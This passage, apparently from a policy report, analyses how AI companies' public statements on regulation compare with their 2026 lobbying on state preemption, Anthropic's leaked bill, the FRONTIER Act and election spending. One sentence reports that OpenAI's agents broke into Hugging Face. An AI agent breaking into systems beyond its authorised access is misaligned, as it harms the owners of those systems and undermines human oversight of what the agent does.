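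### The federal proposals of 2026

In its 2026 legislative framework, the White House told Congress to override unduly burdensome state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted by Just Security. The law firm Kilpatrick wrote in *Big Headlines, Modest Impact* that the country might lose its patchwork of state AI laws without getting much to replace it. A company that endorsed the framework as written would be supporting preemption with only light federal regulation.

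Just Security argues that the industry turned to preemption after states passed nearly 100 measures, rejecting the industry's earlier argument that existing law already covered AI's risks. This may be true of some lobbyists, but it doesn't describe OpenAI well. Before most of those measures existed, OpenAI had asked for federal rules in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024 on the grounds that regulation should be federal.

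In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more serious draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). ArcaMax reported that it would also have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks.

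The draft drew objections from people who otherwise liked it. Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". The Institute for Law & AI called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but advised Congress not to pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

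More than 200 state lawmakers from both parties, representing 42 states, signed a letter against the federal proposal. According to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), they objected that it would override state laws on the development of "any AI model", including laws on models trained on child abuse material. Their criticism points to a mismatch in coverage. The new duties applied to a few very large developers, while the state laws at risk covered many more. A coder comparing duties gained with duties lost should check for this mismatch, because a bill can place heavy demands on OpenAI and Google and still leave everyone else less regulated than before.

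In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require outside evaluators to assess frontier models and, unlike the Anthropic draft that leaked in October, would set standards for who may evaluate them. It would also override state laws that govern frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois, but not child safety laws.

The five large developers' positions on the FRONTIER Act should all be coded as unknown, but their earlier statements support some predictions. In its public agenda, OpenAI accepts preemption once a "comprehensive" federal framework is "in place", and in September it asked Congress for testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act is close enough to those requests that outright opposition from OpenAI would be hard to explain. Google has set no explicit condition on preemption since its 2025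 comment, and neither Microsoft nor Meta has stated one, so these three companies' positions are much harder to predict.

Anthropic's condition is the most precise. In its June framework, Anthropic accepts preemption only if Congress enacts a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework", and only for the functions that the federal law takes over. The company also says that the law shouldn't displace state laws by implication, that complying with it shouldn't protect a developer from lawsuits under state law, and that courts should resolve ambiguous clauses in the states' favor.

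### September at the White House

While Congress considered these bills, the White House preferred voluntary arrangements. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 Trump cancelled a ceremony for an executive order on reviewing frontier models because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Several companies had planned to send executives. He later signed an order that described the review as a voluntary collaboration.

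The accord of 29 September was also voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards.

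Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu. The accord's terms were less demanding than what OpenAI had requested from Congress that same month and what Anthropic had proposed in June, but signing it didn't require either company to withdraw its request.

Later conduct is more informative. In November, Amodei cited the accord as support for embedding evaluators at AI companies, then proposed legislation that went well beyond it, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may be used to improve itself, and the overall pace of frontier development. Unlike Sacks, he clearly didn't regard the accord as a substitute for legislation.

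### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the bill was genuine and said that it represented the proposals in the company's framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

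The bill would have required frontier developers to undergo periodic evaluations by outside bodies registered with the Commerce Department. Evaluators would have had 72 hours to report any imminent risk they found of the kinds listed in the bill. Because these duties were compulsory, the bill is evidence that Anthropic wanted a binding federal law.

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would have overridden state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights laws, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws it would have preempted. Anthropic had publicly supported all three. The same clauses would probably have overridden the outside evaluations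 in the Massachusetts bill, which Anthropic had praised in August.

A company can consistently support a state law and later ask Congress to replace it, and Anthropic had said for years that it preferred a federal standard. The question is whether the federal law Anthropic drafted was strong enough to meet the company's own condition for preemption. The table compares the bill, as Stanciuc, Hashim and Bot Mutiny described it, with the framework.

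| Subject | Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of evaluators | Government publishes standards and explores licensing and ratings | Evaluators certify themselves; Commerce can't set standards for them |
| Grounds for blocking a model | Missing or inadequate evaluations, or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
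| Who decides | An agency, or a court if lawmakers want a safeguard | A federal court, after Commerce makes its own case |
| Updating the rules | An agency reviews at least yearly which developers are covered, and may write rules | Commerce can't define what makes a model safe |
| State powers | States keep control of everything outside the functions Congress takes over | State legislatures and courts can't suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

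The bill was weaker than Anthropic's framework on nearly every subject in the table. Anthropic's best defence is that requiring a court's approval was one of several enforcement options the framework offered for lawmakers to combine. The bill's figures for damage and casualties also match the framework, which had recommended California's definition of catastrophic risk. But that definition refers to a "foreseeable and material" risk, whereas the bill required the risk to be imminent before the government could act. The framework would also have let an agency seek to stop further releases because a developer had skipped its evaluation, even without an emergency.

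The clearest problem is the bill's treatment of evaluators. Anthropic warned in its framework that developers might choose whichever evaluator asked the least of them, and suggested official ratings and random assignment as remedies. The bill contained no standards or licences for evaluators, and it let developers hire and pay their own as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

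By Anthropic's own test, the bill didn't justify the preemption it contained. The entry should read "binding federal law, with preemption that its stated condition did not allow". Anthropic departed from a condition it had published, though this isn't lobbying against regulation in general. A coder should record it just as they would if OpenAI or Google had drafted the bill.

### The objections and Anthropic's answer

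Hashim argued that the bill might have made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. A court would have decided every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not tell courts to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

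Another objection was that only Congress could have strengthened the rules after the law passed, since the law would have overridden state laws and Commerce could not have set standards. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, said the least that supporters of preemption could do was "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time". This objection is particularly strong against Anthropic, which said in its framework that the list of risks and requirements would probably need to change.

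Hashim credited the bill with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. But he concluded that its weaknesses mattered more, and attributed them to Anthropic's wish to protect itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it. That motive would explain the role the bill gives courts and its narrow grounds for blocking a model. It explains the lack of standards for evaluators less well, unless Anthropic feared officials would misuse those too.

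Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He repeated that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and that preemption should be "scalpel-like". He also said that the draft preserved state whistleblower laws and liability lawsuits.

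He then conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also conceded that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm. He defended the use of courts in blocking models but agreed that the bar couldn't be "so high that the power never gets used". He added that the bill would leave the government's other national security powers in place. That partly answers Hashim's claim about existing law, but it doesn't restore the powers that states would lose.

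Cimino compared the proposed court process with how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that frontier AI could cause irreversible harm, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He said workplace safety law already lets officials get a temporary order without notifying the employer. If so, Cimino's comparison supports a faster procedure, and Anthropic's framework included a provisional order of that kind among its options.

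Cimino said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any law that didn't constrain regulation at either the state or the federal level. This suggests that Anthropic saw preemption partly as a concession needed to win votes, which is a reasonable legislative strategy. But it also means that Anthropic's condition was open to negotiation before anyone had publicly asked it to compromise. Mowshowitz made much the same point when he objected that a draft bill shows lawmakers what a company would settle for.

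The promise to revise counts in Anthropic's favour, but it came after the leak and the criticism, so it isn't evidence of what Anthropic would have asked for if the bill had stayed confidential. The FRONTIER Act is a better test. If Hashim is right that the Act is stronger on evaluators and on blocking models, it comes closer to Anthropic's stated condition than Anthropic's own draft did.

### How the companies compare

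| Company | Conduct in 2025 | Conduct in 2026 | Stated condition on preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opposed the moratorium; wanted a federal transparency standard | Binding law, with more preemption than its condition allowed | Federal law must match or exceed the strongest measures in its framework |
| OpenAI | Preemption alone | Binding law that would later override state laws on the same risks | A "comprehensive" federal framework must be "in place" |
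| Google | Preemption with a light law; reported support for the moratorium | Proposed federal oversight of frontier AI; unknown on preemption | None explicit |
| Microsoft | Reported support for the moratorium | Unknown on the federal bills | None stated |
| Meta | Reported support for the moratorium | Unknown on the federal bills | None stated |

OpenAI changed the most. Taken at face value, its 2024 letter to California implied that it would ask the Trump administration for binding rules in 2025. It didn't do so that year, but it did in September 2026. By then, three states had passed frontier AI laws and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the company had much more to gain from a federal law than in 2025.

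It is uncertain whether Microsoft contradicted its earlier position in 2025. It had backed a federal licensing regime in 2023, and the moratorium would not have included licensing. But the evidence that Microsoft supported the moratorium is a report about lobbyists who also represented other companies, and Microsoft may have seen the moratorium as a first step towards federal rules.

### Election spending

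Companies and their executives also spent money on the 2026 elections, and this spending shows which legislators they wanted to help or defeat. Spending from a company's own accounts counts as the company's conduct. Executives' personal donations should be recorded separately, because the company may not have approved them and other executives may disagree.

Leading the Future, the best-known AI super PAC, shows why the distinction between company money and executives' personal money matters. It started in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others. The group said it raised $125 million that year. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million of their own money. OpenAI has said it doesn't fund the group, so OpenAI's entry for company money is zero.

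The group, which OpenAI's president helped fund, says it wants a national framework instead of a patchwork of state laws, a position much like OpenAI's own. But in November 2025 it chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. A month later, OpenAI expressed support for the signed version of that act.

OpenAI can fairly answer that Brockman was acting as a private citizen, and that the signed act was milder than the version Bores had passed. Coding his donation as OpenAI's opposition to the act would be wrong, but so would ignoring it, because Brockman is senior enough to speak for the company. Mascellino reported that he signed the White House accord on its behalf.

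Meta used company money to fund its own political committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and another for California. It had committed about $65 million to them by February 2026. The committees concentrated on state elections and backed candidates of both parties. Meta's stated reason was that inconsistent state rules threatened American innovation and investment in AI. This fits Zuckerberg's later argument against anything that delays American models. It is also fairly direct evidence that Meta wanted less demanding state laws, though it does not show what Meta thought of any particular bill.

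Anthropic also gave $20 million of company money in February 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic said large sums were going to groups that opposed such safeguards and few organisations were working on the other side. Its stated policy goals included opposing preemption without stronger federal protections. An affiliate of Public First Action supported Bores, so money from Anthropic and from OpenAI's president went to opposing sides of the same contest.

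This donation matched Anthropic's stated condition on preemption more closely than its draft bill did eight months later. The two may still be consistent, since Anthropic could oppose preemption unless it came with a strong federal law and also misjudge how strong its own draft was. But based on the donation, one would have expected the draft to have tougher terms.

These sums come from early in the election year, so they are a poor guide to what each side had spent by November. The election results are also a poor guide to conduct. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January. Their win doesn't show that voters rejected one AI group or rewarded another, because super PACs often advertise on subjects unrelated to their donors' interests and tend to back candidates who were likely to win anyway.

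The change of control in Congress will make preemption alone much harder to pass. In early October, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were already bracing for a Democratic Congress. A federal minimum that leaves states free to go further, which the Center for American Progress recommended in 2025, will have a better chance of reaching a vote, although Trump could still veto it. Such a bill would satisfy a company that only wanted Congress to act, but not one that also needed states to stop regulating.

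## Scoring the cases: how much the endorsement adds to the base rate

Most of the cases so far have both a charitable explanation and an unflattering one, and arguing over them one at a time rarely settles which is right. Counting them shows whether companies' earlier statements correctly predicted their later lobbying more often than a guess would have. The result depends heavily on the coding rules, so a coder should set them before coding any cases.

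### The coding rules

- Each row covers one company's conduct on one bill (a firm–bill pair). Bills that a company endorsed together in a single document share a row.
- The statement must come before the conduct. The coder uses the company's latest statement that bears on what the bill does.
- A statement addressed to a different government is an unclear guide unless it mentions the kind of law at issue. Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, for example, is an unclear guide to a Californian bill.
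- Conduct gets a score from −2 to +2. A company scores −2 if it opposes the bill outright, −1 if it asks lawmakers to weaken the bill or exempt it, 0 if it is neutral, +1 if it supports part of the bill or leans in favour, and +2 if it endorses the bill.
- The coder counts unclear cases both ways and reports both totals.

Trade associations do not get separate rows. The rules also exclude several well-known episodes. OpenAI's 2022 white paper on the EU AI Act has no earlier endorsement to compare it with, the EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and the federal moratorium would have placed no duties on developers. OpenAI's comment on the AI Action Plan and Anthropic's leaked draft did not concern a bill before a legislature, but a coder can add these two later as a check.

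| Company and bill | Latest earlier condition | Conduct | Did the condition point the right way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, EU AI Act | 2022, scope | −1 | Yes |
| Microsoft, EU AI Act | 2022, scope; 2023 plan for US licensing | −1 | Unclear |
| Anthropic, SB 1047 | July 2024, content and enforcement | 0 or +1 | Unclear |
| OpenAI, SB 1047 | May 2023, scope, to Congress | −2 | Unclear |
| Google, SB 1047 | 2022, scope, to the EU | −1 or −2 | Unclear |
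| Microsoft, SB 1047 | 2023, scope, to Congress | 0 | Unclear |
| Meta, SB 1047 | None | −1 or −2 | Not tested |
| xAI, SB 1047 | None | +2 | Not tested |
| Anthropic, SB 53 | 2024 and 2025, content | +2 | Yes |
| OpenAI, SB 53 | March 2025, venue | −1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, RAISE Act | July 2024, content and enforcement | −1, then +1 | Unclear |
| OpenAI, RAISE Act | August 2025, uniformity | −1, then +1 | Yes |
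| Anthropic, SB 3444 | July 2024, content | −2 | Yes |
| OpenAI, SB 3444 | August 2025, uniformity | +2, later withdrawn | No |
| Anthropic, SB 315 | July 2025, content and timing | +2 | Unclear |
| OpenAI, SB 315 | April 2026, uniformity | +2 | No |
| Anthropic, Massachusetts | June 2026, content | +2 | Yes |
| OpenAI, Massachusetts | July 2026, uniformity | −1 | Yes |
| Google, Massachusetts | June 2026, content and timing | −1 or −2 | Yes |
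| OpenAI, four Californian bills | July 2026, uniformity | +2 | No |
| OpenAI, FRONTIER Act | June 2026, content | +1 | Yes |

"Yes" means that someone who read the condition alongside the bill would have correctly predicted whether the company would back or resist the bill. The last row reflects partial support. OpenAI's position on the whole FRONTIER Act is unknown, but a spokesperson said in September that the company backed a key provision requiring independent evaluators, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026).

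Nineteen of the 21 pairs have an earlier condition to test. Twelve of those are clear, and the condition correctly predicted the outcome in nine of them, or 75 per cent. Across all 19, the rate would be 47 per cent if the seven unclear cases were all misses and 84 per cent if they were all hits.

Three of Anthropic's six entries are unclear. Lawmakers made only some of the changes it requested to SB 1047, so its letter did not commit it to a position on the amended bill. Anthropic publicly criticized the RAISE Act and later praised it, but the record contains no request to lawmakers. SB 315 required an audit, which went beyond the transparency rules Anthropic had asked for in 2025.

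Anyone who fills in this table from published accounts already knows what the companies did, so they can easily read a vague condition as a correct forecast. People who scored the cases without knowing the outcomes would probably count fewer correct forecasts.

### Does endorsing regulation predict support?

A simple way to measure what an endorsement adds is to divide one rate of opposition by another:

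P(opposes | gave this kind of endorsement) ÷ P(opposes | did not)

If the answer is 1, an observer learns nothing from the endorsement. Below 1, endorsers oppose bills less often than other companies do, and above 1 they oppose them more often. People often call this a likelihood ratio, but statisticians would call it a risk ratio. They would use "likelihood ratio" for how often the bill's opponents had endorsed regulation, divided by how often everyone else had.

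Suppose again that two of five endorsers and four of five other developers oppose a bill. The ratio of opposition rates is 40 per cent divided by 80 per cent, or 0.5. The likelihood ratio in the strict sense divides the share of opponents that had endorsed regulation (two of six, or 33 per cent) by the share of non-opponents that had done so (three of four, or 75 per cent), which gives 0.44.

Under the strict version, an observer who has heard no statements would put the odds that a developer opposes the bill at 6 to 4, or 1.5. If the developer then endorses regulation, the observer multiplies those odds by 0.44 to get about 0.67, or 2 to 3. This is a 40 per cent chance of opposition, which matches the rate among endorsers.

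SB 1047 is the only real case that comes close to having both endorsers and non-endorsers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all supported regulation in some form by 2024. So had Elon Musk of xAI, who called for regulatory oversight of AI as early as 2014, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Two of these five companies opposed the bill. Meta was the closest to a non-endorser, since the Index describes its communications on AI risk as historically "muted", and it also opposed the bill. Dividing the endorsers' opposition rate (40 per cent) by Meta's (100 per cent) gives a ratio of 0.4.

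Endorsing regulation appears to have made opposition much less likely only in comparison with one company, Meta. If any Meta executive had spoken in favour of some AI rules before August 2024, which is quite likely, Meta would count as an endorser, and there would be no non-endorsers left with which to calculate a ratio.

Mistral is another candidate for the comparison group. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has argued that some large companies exaggerate existential risks to win rules that lock out smaller competitors. But Mistral has no recorded position on SB 1047, and Mensch said in 2025 that regulation under the EU AI Act was in a "workable state".

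The comparison group has since shrunk further. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published new calls for limits on AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British proposal for a global pact. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Even Zuckerberg considers some government policy necessary. Knowing that a large American developer wants AI regulated is now almost no help in predicting what it will do about a particular bill.

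### Does the type of condition predict the direction?

Companies attach different conditions, so a coder can compare venue and uniformity conditions, which depend on what other governments do, with all the others. This comparison must exclude SB 3444, because opposing that bill meant wanting developers to face more liability.

On the other state bills, five pairs in the table have a venue or uniformity condition and nine have some other kind. If the coder scores OpenAI and Anthropic on the stricter version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed, companies resisted the bill in three of the five pairs (60 per cent) and four of the nine (44 per cent), a ratio of 1.35. If the coder uses the signed version, which both companies welcomed, the shares fall to 40 per cent and 33 per cent, a ratio of 1.2.

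Both figures are close enough to 1 that the type of condition alone is a poor predictor. All five venue and uniformity pairs also belong to OpenAI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the type of condition from the effect of the company.

Comparing the actual wording of a condition with a bill seems to work better. It gave the right direction in nine of the 12 clear cases, whereas always guessing that the company would resist the bill would have been right in six. But assuming that Anthropic wants the stricter outcome and everyone else wants the looser one also gets nine right, and it requires no reading. The three errors under that rule are OpenAI's support for SB 315, the four Californian bills and the provision in the FRONTIER Act.

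This rule was made with hindsight, and nobody could have used it in 2023 to predict how Anthropic would behave. Still, it suggests that some of the statements' apparent value comes from knowing who made them.

All three clear misses are OpenAI's, and none involves endorsing regulation and then fighting it. In Illinois (SB 315) and California, OpenAI backed rules more demanding than its condition implied. It also backed a liability shield that its condition should have led it to question. Its opposition to SB 1047, a state bill, comes closest to the familiar accusation, but that case is unclear because Altman had been addressing Congress.

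OpenAI's comment on the AI Action Plan and Anthropic's leaked draft both departed from what the companies had said earlier. Adding them back as misses worsens the record to nine out of 14, or 64 per cent, and gives Anthropic its first clear miss.

### How little a dozen cases can settle

Nine of the clear cases come from state bills that companies lobbied on before September 2026. Seven were hits and two were misses, a hit rate of 78 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval of about 40 to 97 per cent.

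The interval contains every true hit rate that would make seven hits in nine cases reasonably unsurprising. If conditions pointed the right way only 40 per cent of the time, a coder would still get seven or more hits about 2.5 per cent of the time. If they did so 97 per cent of the time, seven or fewer hits would be about as rare. The data therefore fit both a method slightly worse than tossing a coin and one that is almost always right. Tossing a coin would give at least seven hits about 9 per cent of the time.

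Using all 12 clear cases hardly helps, because the interval for nine hits in 12 is still about 43 to 95 per cent. These calculations also assume that the cases are independent, which they aren't, so the real uncertainty is greater.

### Do listed conditions predict the amendments?

This comparison counts requests rather than bills. The released papers on the EU AI Act contain four requests from Google, and its earlier condition fully covered three of them. Microsoft's earlier condition covered one of its five requests fully and two partly. Anthropic's July 2024 list covered its August objections to SB 1047 about customer checks, reporting deadlines and whistleblowers, but not the one about audits. OpenAI's earlier calls for uniform state laws covered its requests that New York follow California and that Massachusetts follow Illinois.

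That makes nine of 15 requests, or 11 counting partial matches. The proportion is no higher than for the direction of lobbying, but these matches are harder to guess. Anyone could predict that a company would want a bill weakened, whereas predicting that OpenAI would accept an annual audit and object to evaluations every four months requires knowing what it had said.

The figure still has weaknesses. Several requests came from the same letters, and nobody can count the requests companies made privately. A long list of conditions will also match more later requests than a short one because it covers more subjects.

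### Errors that bias the count

The easiest mistake is to start with famous contradictions. A coder who examined only OpenAI's conduct on SB 1047 and SB 3444 would find no clear hits and might conclude that the company's statements were worthless. Both episodes deserved coverage, but journalists rarely write about a company that does what it said it would. A coder can avoid this bias by choosing the bills first and then looking up every large developer's position on each, including positions that were unremarkable.

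Another mistake is to count one company's repeated position as several pieces of evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 14 of the 21 rows, and five of those rest on OpenAI's argument for uniform state laws. The clear record is five hits out of five if OpenAI is left out, but six out of nine if Anthropic is left out.

Trade associations can inflate the count in a similar way. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote a letter opposing Illinois's SB 315, and recording that letter under both Google and Meta would count it as two acts of opposition.

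The hardest problem is that a company's conditions can change the bill. Legislators rewrote SB 1047 partly along the lines Anthropic had asked for, and Anthropic then leaned in favour of it. OpenAI urged Governor Hochul to match California's law and then supported the result. In both cases the company's later support partly reflects its success in lobbying, so it's weaker evidence that the original statement was a sincere forecast of what the company would do.

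SB 53 raises the same difficulty, even though nobody has shown that Anthropic caused its amendments. A September 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Anthropic as a supporter, along with amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. We don't know whether Anthropic would have endorsed the bill without those amendments. A coder can limit this error by scoring a company's first request on the original text separately from its final position on the amended text.

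### Two existing scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's Index assesses nine AI companies using 37 indicators. One of them, "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", describes what each company did about particular laws, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The Institute does not publish a score for that indicator. Seven experts review the evidence, and those assigned to a subject give each company a single grade for the whole subject. Lobbying falls under information sharing, which also covers matters such as publishing the instructions given to chatbots. Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+, but readers can't tell how much lobbying affected those grades.

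AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, records company advocacy without grading it. It lists positions bill by bill, links to original documents and, where possible, uses the labels that companies registered with the California legislature. It is better suited to counting firm–bill pairs, but according to the Index it was last updated in September 2025.

The scorecards disagree on several entries in the table:

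- On SB 53, the Index says OpenAI had no public stance, while AI Lab Watch says it opposed the bill. The Index does mention OpenAI's letter asking California to accept compliance with other frameworks, but files it under preemption. "Sought an exemption" describes the letter better than either entry.
- On the final version of SB 1047, the Index gives Anthropic "cautious support" and AI Lab Watch calls it neutral.
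- The Index says Meta lobbied against SB 1047, while AI Lab Watch gives its registered position as "Concerns". Meta's own letter said that the bill would "deter AI innovation", according to Local News Matters, so the registered label understates its opposition.
- On the RAISE Act, the Index has no entry for Anthropic's position, while AI Lab Watch notes Jack Clark's criticism.

The Index also attributes associations' positions to their members, but inconsistently. It counts the CCIA's opposition to SB 315 under both Google and Meta, and TechNet's opposition to SB 53 under Google. OpenAI and Anthropic were also TechNet members as of 2024, but their entries don't mention it. The committee's analysis gives TechNet's position as "oppose unless amended", which is milder than the outright opposition the Index reports.

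Some of the Index's summaries also misstate the companies' arguments. In its letter on SB 1047, OpenAI objected to a state being in charge, but the Index lists its objections as the bill's requirements for outside evaluations and incident reports. The Index also includes licensing among the requirements Meta disliked in the bill, which had no licensing scheme.

One of the Index's main findings is that reassuring public messages from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their commercial conduct and "legislative stance", so stated commitments are an unreliable guide to safety practice. That may be right about commercial conduct, but the only legislative stance the Index records for xAI is Musk's support for SB 1047, which he said California "should probably pass", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 table.

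The Future of Life Institute, which organizes the grading, campaigns on AI risk. One of its seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which sponsored SB 53 and clashed with OpenAI over it. The Institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether her role made any difference.

### Forecasts from the statements of late 2026

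Writing down forecasts before companies act avoids hindsight bias, but some recent statements are too vague to forecast from. Suleyman did not specify a rule. According to VandeHei and Allen, Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans, but it's hard to say which bills would satisfy them. Three other statements are specific enough. The probabilities below are the table's rate of nine in 12, adjusted by judgement.

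The earliest result should come from Massachusetts, where negotiators have until 5 January 2027 to agree on a bill. If the final text keeps compulsory outside evaluations every 120 days, there is a 70 per cent chance that OpenAI will publicly object or ask the governor to reject them by 31 January. This forecast is based on OpenAI's August letter and its stated preference for federal rules on technical assessments. If the negotiators keep only an annual audit like Illinois's, OpenAI has no stated reason to object.

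The next forecast tests whether OpenAI wants federal rules or mainly wants relief from state ones. The FRONTIER Act, which would override state frontier laws, will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If a congressional committee votes by 31 December 2027 on a bill that requires independent evaluations but leaves state frontier laws in force, there is a 65 per cent chance that OpenAI will ask for preemption of those laws but not for removal of the evaluations. Asking to remove them would contradict what OpenAI told Reuters in September.

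Anthropic has promised to revise its leaked draft so that states could still set standards for evaluators. The last forecast is that if Anthropic publishes or confirms a new draft by 30 June 2027, there is an 85 per cent chance the draft will include that change.

In November, Amodei proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Including this wait in the draft would be a harder test, with an estimated probability of 50 per cent. According to Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in October that the company was still working out "if or how" to turn its ideas on pacing into policy language.

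These forecasts are void if the occasion never arises, which is a real possibility for the federal ones. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Democrats may move faster after they take control of Congress in January, since their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

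## Why statements and lobbying part: rival explanations and evidence from other industries

People who agree on what a company said and did can still disagree about why. OpenAI called for regulation in 2023 and opposed SB 1047 in 2024. It may have been bluffing, protecting its market position or bending to political pressure, or it may have thought SB 1047 was a bad bill. Telling these explanations apart matters because they lead to different forecasts of how OpenAI will respond to the next bill.

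### Four explanations

The most cynical explanation is that companies endorse regulation to delay it, since an endorsement doesn't bind them to anything. A company that says it supports the right kind of regulation avoids looking reckless, as it would if it rejected all regulation, and gets invited to discuss what the right kind is, possibly for years. In *How foes become allies*, a study of American climate politics, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) point out that a firm can even propose a policy it knows will fail to stall the process.

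A company might also want rules because they would burden its rivals more. The economist George Stigler theorized that industries usually acquire regulation and benefit from it, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies his theory to large technology companies. An audit that costs a large developer a tiny share of its revenue could be a serious expense for a small one. A company that already has a safety team could comply more cheaply than an equally large competitor without one.

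A third possible explanation is accommodation. The company would prefer no new law, but if one is coming anyway, it is better off backing a mild law than letting its critics write a harsh one. It may lobby hard for the mild law, but only while a harsher one remains a threat.

Finally, the company may sincerely want regulation but object to real defects in particular bills. AI laws are hard to draft, and the people who build the models may notice problems that legislators miss.

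| Explanation | What the company should do if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Find a new condition whenever lawmakers meet the old one | Helping to pass a binding law that might otherwise have failed |
| Burdening rivals | Back rules that it can meet more cheaply than its competitors, and resist exemptions for them | Asking lawmakers to exempt competitors or to make compliance cheaper for everyone |
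| Accommodation | Back mild rules when strict ones look likely, and lose interest when they don't | Pressing for binding rules when nobody is threatening any |
| Sincere objection | Raise the same objections with every audience, and drop them once lawmakers fix the defects | Asking in private for something weaker than it supports in public |

More than one explanation can be true of the same company. Its safety staff may sincerely want a law that its lobbyists see as the least bad option.

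### When costless talk is informative

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and don't bind the sender. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can still be informative if the sender and the listener want similar enough things.

In a simple version of the model, the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A company knows the number and a legislator doesn't. The legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger, while the company always wants them 0.1 looser. The company can't credibly report the exact number, because the legislator knows the company would have a reason to understate it.

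But the company can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The legislator then chooses the middle of the range the company names, which is 0.85 for "above" and 0.35 for "below". When the danger is exactly 0.7, the company wants rules of 0.6, which is equally far from both choices. It prefers the stricter rules when the danger is higher and the looser ones when it is lower, so it has no reason to lie.

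The dividing line is at 0.5 plus twice the gap between what the company and the legislator want. If the gap grows to 0.25, the line reaches 1 and the legislator can no longer learn anything from the company's messages.

The example suggests that legislators should take a company's broad statements more seriously than its precise ones, and that warnings are more informative than reassurance, since "above" narrows the danger to a range of 0.3 and "below" only to a range of 0.7. But the example assumes that the company wants looser rules than the legislator does. If the company would profit from strict rules because they hurt its rivals, the legislator should be more suspicious of its warnings.

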